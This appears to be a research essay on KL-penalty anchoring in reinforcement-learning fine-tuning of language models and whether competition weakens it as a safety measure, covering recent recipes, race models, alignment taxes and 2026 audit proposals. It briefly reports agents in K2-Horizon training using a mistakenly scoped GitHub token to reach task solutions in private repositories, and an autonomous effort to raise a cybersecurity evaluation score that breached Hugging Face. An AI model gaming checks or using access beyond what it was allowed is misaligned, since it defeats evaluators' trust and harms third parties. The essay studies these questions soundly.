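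The controller has since fallen out of use. The TRL library deleted it in a rewrite, and open-instruct, the training code of the research institute Ai2, defaults to a constant β of 0.05. Such defaults are a poor guide to the values developers use. In a public open-instruct run that Lambert presents as healthy, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with β = 0. Its reward climbed over about a million episodes, while the KL divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated. Developers still monitor the divergence when they do not penalise it, because a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

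### Recipes without a penalty

*GLM-5* (2026) describes an open-weight, 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. In the reasoning stage of training, the developers combined GRPO with IcePop, an existing method for handling numerical differences between the sampling and training programs. They removed IcePop's original KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement".

The developers state this in a single sentence and report no comparison run. The statement is good evidence of what they believed about the penalty, but not of how much the penalty would have limited their gains.

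The developers' choice of problems makes the belief plausible, because for a given β, the penalty holds back rare successes the most. They kept mathematics and science problems that GLM-4.7, the previous model, solved rarely or never, but that stronger models could solve. At the small values of β most developers use, however, any gain from removing the penalty probably came from faster learning rather than a higher limit on performance.

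A later stage trained GLM-5 for general quality, partly with learned reward models. The developers acknowledge that these are easier to exploit, so they combined them with fixed rules and judgements from language models. They also added responses written by human experts, because optimising on model-written text tends to produce a verbose and formulaic style. Both measures were meant to limit drift, the first through the reward and the second through the data. The developers' statement about removing the penalty concerns the reasoning stage, so it doesn't show whether they used one here.

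GLM-5 was not the first model to go without, since DAPO's developers had already removed the penalty.

The more recent *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which are unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. For the largest, with 375 billion parameters, the developers used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to train five separate experts, in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. They list the omission among the ordinary settings, next to the choice of optimiser, and give no reason for it there, which may mean it had become routine.

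The search expert's run shows that training can level off without an anchor. Its average reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8% and was flat after step 20. The 96,000-token limit increasingly constrained the expert. Its longest attempts already reached the limit, and the share of attempts cut off grew from 14% to 22%.

The knowledge-work expert did better, with pass@1 rising from 73.3% to 89.3% and pass@32 from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from greater reliability, but the expert also solved some problems that it had previously failed in all 32 attempts. These figures come from the training prompts, and 32 attempts are far fewer than the hundreds at which Yue and colleagues saw base models pull ahead.

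The developers still had to guard against a loss of variety. They gave the search and knowledge-work experts a small bonus for varied output. When they applied the mathematics recipe to a late checkpoint of their smallest model, its outputs lost variety, so they alternated between mathematics and coding instead.

Lambert attributes the penalty's shrinking role to verifiable rewards being much harder to over-optimise than learned ones. That is probably right in general, but K2-Horizon is a counterexample. The developers had put a GitHub access token into the agents' working environments. By mistake, the token also gave access to the university's private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks. An automatic check can easily accept a copied solution. An anchor might have slowed the spread of such copying, but the obvious remedy was to remove the access.

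### Kimi's pull toward the previous policy

Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use no KL penalty and no reference policy. For K2, this is true only of the initial model. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the previous policy writes several responses to each problem, and training then minimises the average of

( r − r̄ − τ · log( π / π_old ) )²

Here r is the response's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that problem, π_old is the previous policy, and τ is a positive constant that the developers included for stability.

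For a single response, this expression is zero when

π = π_old · exp( (r − r̄) / τ )

This is approximately the formula for the best anchored policy, with τ in place of β and the previous policy in place of the initial model. The match is not exact because the average reward replaces the constant that would make the probabilities sum to one. Kimi K2's anchor therefore moved at every iteration. Such an anchor sets no lasting ceiling on gains and no limit on total drift.

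The term's pull is also weaker than the formula suggests. When an iteration begins, the policy and the previous policy are identical, so the logarithm is zero and the term doesn't change the gradient's direction. The pull starts only after the policy has moved away from the version that generated the responses.

Kimi K2 had a second anchor, similar to InstructGPT's. To prevent forgetting, the developers selected high-quality examples by hand and kept training on them during reinforcement learning. They found that this anchor substantially improved the model's performance across a broader range of subjects.

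Kimi K2's developers also updated the reward during training. The model judged its own responses to open-ended requests, and the developers kept retraining the judge on problems with checkable answers as the policy changed. This was meant to extend the range of responses the judge could score reliably, whereas a penalty keeps the policy within that range.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a revised loss that penalises the square of log(π/π_old) for each token. The loss also ignores the reward signal for any token whose probability has changed too much since sampling. The developers found this cutoff essential for stability in long tasks with many tool calls.

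*Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in July. Lambert's description is the only support for the claim that the model was trained with neither a penalty nor a reference model. That description omits K2's pull toward the previous policy, so the safest reading is that it rules out only a penalty toward the initial model.

### The recipes in order

Four recent recipes in the table have a KL penalty or a similar pull toward an earlier policy: ProRL, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and the first stage of Ring-Zero.

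| Date | Developer or model | Anchor | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues | Frozen, with β adjusted to a target KL | Hold the divergence at a chosen level |
| 2022 | OpenAI, InstructGPT | Replay of pretraining text | Repair losses on language tests |
| 2022 | Anthropic, Bai and colleagues | Frozen, β = 0.001 | Possibly unnecessary, in the researchers' view |
| 2025 | NVIDIA, ProRL | Moving, β = 0.0001 | Stability and variety |
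| July 2025 | Moonshot AI, *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Pull toward the previous policy, plus selected data | Stability, less forgetting |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI, *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Pull toward the previous policy, plus a token limit | Stability in long tasks |
| 2026 | Zhipu AI and Tsinghua, *GLM-5* | No penalty in reasoning training, distillation from earlier checkpoints at the end | Faster improvement, then recovery of lost skills |
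| 2026 | Tang and colleagues, Ring-Zero | Moving, β = 0.0001, then no penalty | Stability, then freer exploration |
| 2026 | Ivison and colleagues, TMax | No penalty | Higher reward |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3, as Lambert describes it | No penalty toward the initial model | None in Lambert's account |
| 2026 | Mohamed bin Zayed University, *K2-Horizon* | No penalty | None beside the setting |

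Some developers have clearly loosened the anchor to the initial model, but by less than it appears. At the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, the penalty already had little effect on which policy was best, so lowering β to zero removes only a weak influence on the path of training. Abandoning the 2019 controller was a bigger change because it removed a limit that developers had set on purpose.

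Comparing values of β across recipes also can't show the trend, because β isn't always the weight of a KL penalty. In GLM-5's reasoning stage, β = 2 sets how much mismatch between two programs is tolerated, and in Kimi K2.5's loss, β is the upper end of the range for token changes.

Safety isn't among the reasons in the table, but two of the developers addressed it in other ways. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on safety directly, using one model to write attacks, a second to respond and a third to judge the responses. The K2-Horizon developers tested safety after training. Distance from an earlier model has no stated role in either recipe's safety work.

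All the table's entries after 2022 come from open-weight projects or published research models. The OpenAI and Anthropic entries are at least four years old, and Google has no entry. The table therefore doesn't show whether these three companies anchor their current models, which include the most capable ones. It also lists only a selection of recipes, so it can't show what share of open-weight developers have dropped the penalty.

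### Limits on each step

Lambert argues that training runs now fail more often because the policy has moved away from the version that produced the data than because it has moved away from the initial model. This is because agents now take more than 20 turns on a task, and developers often update the policy before the task is finished. Developers have focused on the first problem.

GLM-5's filter compares the probabilities that the sampling and training programs give to the same token when both use the same model weights. If one probability is more than twice the other, training ignores the token. K2-Horizon's developers kept such tokens in training but capped their weight at 2. They also discarded any attempt that contained a token from a policy more than five updates old.

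These rules keep the data usable, but they don't limit how far the policy can move from the initial model. Both programs receive the new weights as training proceeds, so their probabilities can agree closely even when the policy has moved far from that model.

PPO's clipping similarly penalizes moving away from the latest policy, so its reference changes with every batch. Colletti and Holzinger proved that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty between successive policies, if the strength of that penalty varies from sample to sample. The strength is zero while a probability stays within the permitted range and jumps at the edge. On five simulated robot-control tasks, clipping and the KL penalty produced indistinguishable training curves.

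GLM-5's training settings stop rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it has risen by 28% in one update. Suppose a token starts at 0.1% and its probability rises by the full 28% each time. After 26 updates, it reaches 61%. For that token choice, each update diverges from the previous policy by at most 0.04 nats, but the final policy diverges from the initial model by 3.6 nats. A penalty for diverging from the initial model would have grown throughout, while the limit on each update stays the same.

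Newer versions measure the change better, but they still compare the policy only with the version that produced the data. One that Lambert describes, DPPO, uses the difference between two probabilities instead of their ratio. A token that goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled in probability, but the difference is only a tenth of a percentage point. A token that goes from 50% to 60% has a ratio of just 1.2, but the difference is a hundred times larger. DPPO permits the first change, which is harmless, and can block the second.

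### Distillation from earlier checkpoints

With β = 0, the objective does not include the base model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns that this leaves the policy open to catastrophic forgetting. Training in stages adds to the risk, because each stage can erode what the model learned in earlier ones. GLM-5's developers tried to recover those losses in a final stage they call on-policy cross-stage distillation.

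In this stage, the model being trained is the student, and the final checkpoints of earlier stages are its teachers. The student writes a response, and the learning signal for each token is

log( π_teacher / π_student )

If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the signal is +1.1 and the token becomes more likely. If the figures are reversed, the signal is −1.1.

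This signal, averaged over the student's own responses, equals −KL(student ‖ teacher). That is the usual KL penalty with an earlier checkpoint as the reference and no task reward. The developers removed the penalty from reasoning training, then used the same divergence as the whole objective of the last stage.

A penalty toward the initial model would have worked against the gains from reasoning training. Distillation from the checkpoint at the end of that training can protect those gains from damage in later stages, because the checkpoint already contains them. Each teacher is used only on prompts from its own training set, so the student can follow a different teacher on other prompts.

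Distillation can't restore behaviour that the teachers had already lost. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests before reasoning training, 90% after it and 85% after the later stages. Distilling from the reasoning checkpoint would restore the rate to at most 90%, and only if the prompts drew out refusals. The developers list the checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, reasoning training and general training as sources of the skills to recover, but not the pretrained base model.

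As with any penalty that puts the policy first, the student may also recover a teacher's usual answers without the rarer ones.

Other developers use distillation to combine specialists. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five coding experts trained separately and then distilled into one model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve experts. Moonshot AI trained teachers for different subjects and three levels of reasoning effort for Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3*, a summary by the newsletter arxiviq. In these recipes, the teachers are the models that reinforcement learning has changed most, and distillation passes on their new abilities along with any drift they picked up.

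K2-Horizon's developers merged their largest model's experts by combining weights, which took a few minutes. A weight matrix can be broken down into a set of directions and their strengths, called singular values. For some matrices, the merged model takes its directions from the experts but keeps the base model's singular values. This preserves part of the base model exactly, though singular values have no simple relation to behaviour. The developers then fine-tuned the merged model on 330 billion tokens, aiming to close the remaining gaps.

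### A new base model

Even a strict frozen anchor usually lasts only one model generation. When developers pretrain a new model, later training starts from that model, and a penalty would compare the policy with the new model instead of its predecessor.

GLM-5's base model has 744 billion parameters, compared with GLM-4.5's 355 billion, and its developers trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. Solar Open 2 took only about 2.3% of its parameters from Solar Open 1, because the rest did not fit the new design. Kimi K2.5 is more closely based on its predecessor. Its developers continued training a checkpoint from near the end of Kimi K2's pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. After that much training, its starting point for reinforcement learning may still behave quite differently from Kimi K2's.

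Old models also influence new ones through training data, and a KL penalty doesn't measure that influence. Moonshot AI used Kimi K2, its reasoning version and several internal models to write candidate responses for Kimi K2.5's supervised fine-tuning. If an earlier model had learned an undesirable behavior, some of those responses could pass it to the new model before reinforcement learning began. Anchoring reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model would then help preserve that behavior.

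The new run's KL curve would not show how far behaviour has shifted between generations, because it starts at zero regardless of the reference model. To measure that shift, a developer has to run the same tests on the old and new models.

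## Whether competition makes anchoring an unstable safety measure

Several developers have dropped the penalty toward the initial model, often because they expected faster learning or higher reward without it. If competition drives such choices, developers may not keep an anchor for the sake of safety either. The argument runs as follows:

1. Making the anchor stronger costs some capability.
2. The developer sees that cost at once.
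3. The safety benefit comes later, goes largely to other people and is hard to measure.
4. Outsiders cannot see β, so they cannot reward a developer for a strong anchor or punish one for a weak anchor.
5. Developers who compete on capability therefore lower β over time.

Nobody appears to have published this argument about anchors. It applies a broader argument about the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an AI system that does what people intend rather than one that may not.

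### The alignment tax

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Wiktionary. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, distinguished lost performance, the expense of alignment work and the delay before release. An anchor that caps capability imposes a performance tax, while one that only slows training delays release and raises computing costs.

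Leike proposed measuring a performance tax by the extra computation an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the extra computation is 30%. (Leike's figure is 40%, which counts all the computation on those tasks.)

Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted the other two. Leike acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways. A developer without competitors also has an incentive to avoid the tax, since customers pay less for a weaker model and each day of delay costs revenue.

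The alignment tax can also be negative, meaning that alignment training makes a model more useful. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's fine-tuning also removed most of the losses on standard tests, so in that case an anchor reduced the alignment tax.

### A model of the race

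*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; also a 2016 article in *AI and Society*) models how competition affects how much safety developers choose. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety offsets a unit of capability.

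The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all of them choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s · e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

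s · e / μ = 1/n, or s = μ / (e · n)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The safety level falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It rises with μ because cutting safety matters less when capabilities vary widely.

The table gives the chance of a disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
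| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capability increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak cuts its safety further, because it would otherwise seldom win. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, so a close rival makes the leader take more risk. With five teams and no information about capability, halving the enmity reduces the risk from 60% to 20%.

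Adding teams usually increases the risk, but not always. If teams know only their own capability, with μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

If s stands for the strength of an anchor, the model supports the claim that competition weakens the anchor, but it does not imply that β keeps falling. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team responds to the others by cutting its safety a little more, until they reach an equilibrium. β would then fall further only if conditions changed, such as through new competitors, greater enmity or a smaller benefit from the anchor.

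Another assumption of the model is that safety always reduces capability. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to work well in the real world. Anchoring is a good example, since Liao and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both saw training collapse without a small KL penalty.

### The part of the anchor that pays for itself

An anchor can raise capability up to a certain strength and lower it beyond that. Let b be β divided by the value that gives the highest capability, so that capability peaks at b = 1. Suppose that, for b between 0 and 2,

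capability = 60 + 20b − 10b²

expected harm from drift = 30 − 10b

with both measured in the same units of value. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a developer's best choice can differ from society's.

| b | Capability | Expected harm | Capability minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| 1.05 | 69.98 | 19.5 | 50.5 |
| 1.5 | 67.5 | 15 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 50 |

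Society does best at b = 1.5. A developer who bears none of the harm chooses b = 1, and one who bears a tenth of it chooses b = 1.05. Even the developer who bears none of the harm increases anchoring from 0 to 1, because this raises capability by 10 points, and it also cuts harm by 10 points. Increasing anchoring from 1 to 1.5 would prevent another 5 points of harm but lower capability by 2.5 points, so that developer has no private reason to do it.

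Competition can make capability more valuable to the developer, because a small lead may win many customers. If capability counts five times as much, a developer who bears all the harm chooses b = 1.1 instead of 1.5. But competition never pushes b below 1 in this example, because weakening the anchor past that point would make the model less capable.

Tightening the anchor slightly near the peak also reduces capability very little. Moving from b = 1 to 1.05 lowers capability by only 0.025 points and harm by 0.5. A developer with even a slight concern for safety could therefore anchor a little more tightly than capability alone would justify. The loss of capability grows quickly with further tightening.

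The developer's best choice can change if engineers find another way to keep training stable. Suppose capability is then 70 at every b from 0 to 1. The developer can drop the anchor without losing capability and save the computation needed to run the reference model. If it does, expected harm rises from 20 to 30, even though competition is no fiercer and the developer cares about safety as much as before.

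Some published recipes can plausibly be read this way. Tang and colleagues dropped the penalty once training was stable, and Ivison and colleagues used other methods to stabilise it. In such cases β falls because the anchor no longer has a private benefit, which competition alone does not explain.

An anchor used to stabilise training may also provide much less safety as a side effect than it does in the example. The penalties that prevented collapse in the work of Liao and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues were weak enough to allow a very large change in disposition.

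### What developers and outsiders can see

A developer can see right away how much an anchor limits gains only by also training without it. The GLM-5 developers reported no such comparison when they removed their penalty to speed up learning. Early results can also mislead developers. Hong and colleagues' unanchored model led at most steps before its score began to fall, so a developer who looked only at the early part of the run would have overestimated how much anchoring limits gains. Developers may therefore loosen an anchor further than is best for capability.

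The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, on why companies skip precautions, argues that the danger of a faster rival and the possibility that precautions will prove unnecessary are more salient before release than the safety benefits. The precautions may seem worthwhile only after something has gone wrong.

Some safety losses are easy to measure. Shao and colleagues tested a model's safety every ten training steps and detected a fall in refusals well before any release. A developer can also bear some of the harm directly. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that a breach of the AI company Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The breach happened during an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The account doesn't connect the breach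 to a weak anchor, but it does show that unsafe behaviour can quickly harm a developer.

Outsiders cannot see β for most closed models, but many developers of open-weight models publish their training settings. Even then, outsiders can learn little from β without the code that computes the penalty.

Outsiders can learn more from the trained models. Anyone who has the weights of two models with the same token vocabulary can estimate their divergence by sampling responses from one and comparing the probabilities that both assign to them. Outsiders can also give both models the same safety tests, which doesn't require knowing β and works across different designs. For closed models, they need the developer's permission to measure the divergence, and probably to test versions that the company uses only internally.

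### Competition among safety measures

A developer who cares about safety may still replace the anchor with a better safety measure. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer with a limited "safety budget", the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety. Such a developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for a given loss of usefulness. Suppose the developer will accept a 3% loss of capability, and an anchor would use all of it. If direct safety training prevents more harm with a 1% loss, replacing the anchor with that training could make the model safer.

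A lower β does not prove that a developer cares less about safety. Moonshot AI, for example, trained Kimi K2 directly on adversarial safety prompts. But a replacement for anchoring needs to prevent the same drift, and direct training on refusals may not prevent changes that nobody thought to test for.

Redwood Research also argues that making a developer more capable can increase its safety budget, because further capability is worth less to one that already has a lot of it. This agrees with the race model, in which a larger lead lets the leader take less risk. The effect is probably weak, since discoveries spread between companies through products and hiring.

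The budget model stops working when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs, such as regulators or the public. A company then has reason to adopt whatever satisfies them, which may not be what reduces risk most. Measures that are easy to explain and verify have an advantage. A minimum value of β is not easy to explain or verify, and a company could meet it with a penalty that has almost no effect.

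### Reducing the cost of an anchor

The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with the tax. Developers can find ways to pay it, through persuasion or coordination, or researchers can reduce it.

Selective anchors sacrifice less of the gain from self-improvement. Liu and colleagues, for example, anchored refusal features with little effect on reasoning gains. Competition gives developers little reason to remove such an anchor, but also little reason to add one, so a small amount of outside pressure may still be necessary. A selective anchor also protects only the behaviours its designers chose, so guarding against unexpected drift still sacrifices as much of the gain as before.

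Developers could also use strong anchors where models do not compete for customers. Leike's example is AI systems that do alignment research. If this research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget with no alignment tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. A company could therefore afford to use a heavily anchored model for this work while selling a less anchored one. That would not by itself make the commercial model safer, and Leike warns that performance taxes could compound if they rise with each model generation.

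### Audits of training

An outside auditor could check a developer's anchors without making the settings public. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

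In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). They will also announce, by the end of 2026, a process for introducing controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", with the stated aim of preventing models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

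None of these reported commitments covers β or any other training setting, or requires developers to measure drift across model generations. The companies could still include such measurements in the controls they have yet to announce.

An audit of β alone would be easy to pass, because even a frozen anchor is reset with each new base model. A more useful audit would compare every generation with the same early model. If auditors allowed the refusal rate to fall by up to 2 percentage points per generation, ten successive models could pass while the rate fell from 99% to 79%. Comparing each model with the first would reveal the full 20-point decline.

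### Public commitments

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies adopt responsible practices partly to attract employees. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He also acknowledges that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom.

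This mechanism requires candidates or customers to know about the practice and care about it, and few people choose an employer based on its use of a KL penalty. A commitment to publish how each new model's behaviour differs from its predecessors' would be easier to understand and would let developers choose how to limit drift.

Amodei proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. None of the five specifically addresses anchoring or drift. But the risk assessments would cover alignment each time a company began to train or internally deploy a new frontier model, so a law could add a comparison with earlier generations. Embedded evaluators, with roughly the same access as employees, could check whether the comparison was sound and how any anchor worked in practice.

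### Slowing down together

If an anchor only delays capability, a general slowdown would make the anchor easier to keep. Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, because each may prefer that everyone slow down but fear doing so alone.

Anthropic has taken one such step alone, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a company under strong competitive pressure will sometimes accept a noticeable delay for safety.

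The delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The group expects more from waiting periods between developing a model and using it to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In the group's model, applying that wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

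A waiting period would give developers time to test for drift before a model influenced the next one, but it would not necessarily remove the incentive to loosen an anchor. If anchored training takes three weeks longer and the wait begins when training ends, the developer still finishes three weeks behind a competitor with a looser anchor. A rule setting the earliest date for the next model would remove that disadvantage if the anchored run could finish in time.

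Any such agreement also needs a way for companies to verify one another's compliance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that pacing should be predictable and verifiable across the frontier instead of relying on ad hoc decisions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports a similar view from Anthropic, that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted Anthropic's call was genuine.

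Coordination can also create legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. An agreement to keep anchors above a certain strength could prompt a similar lawsuit, because it would restrict how competitors improve their products. A legal requirement to measure and disclose drift would not depend on the companies agreeing with each other.
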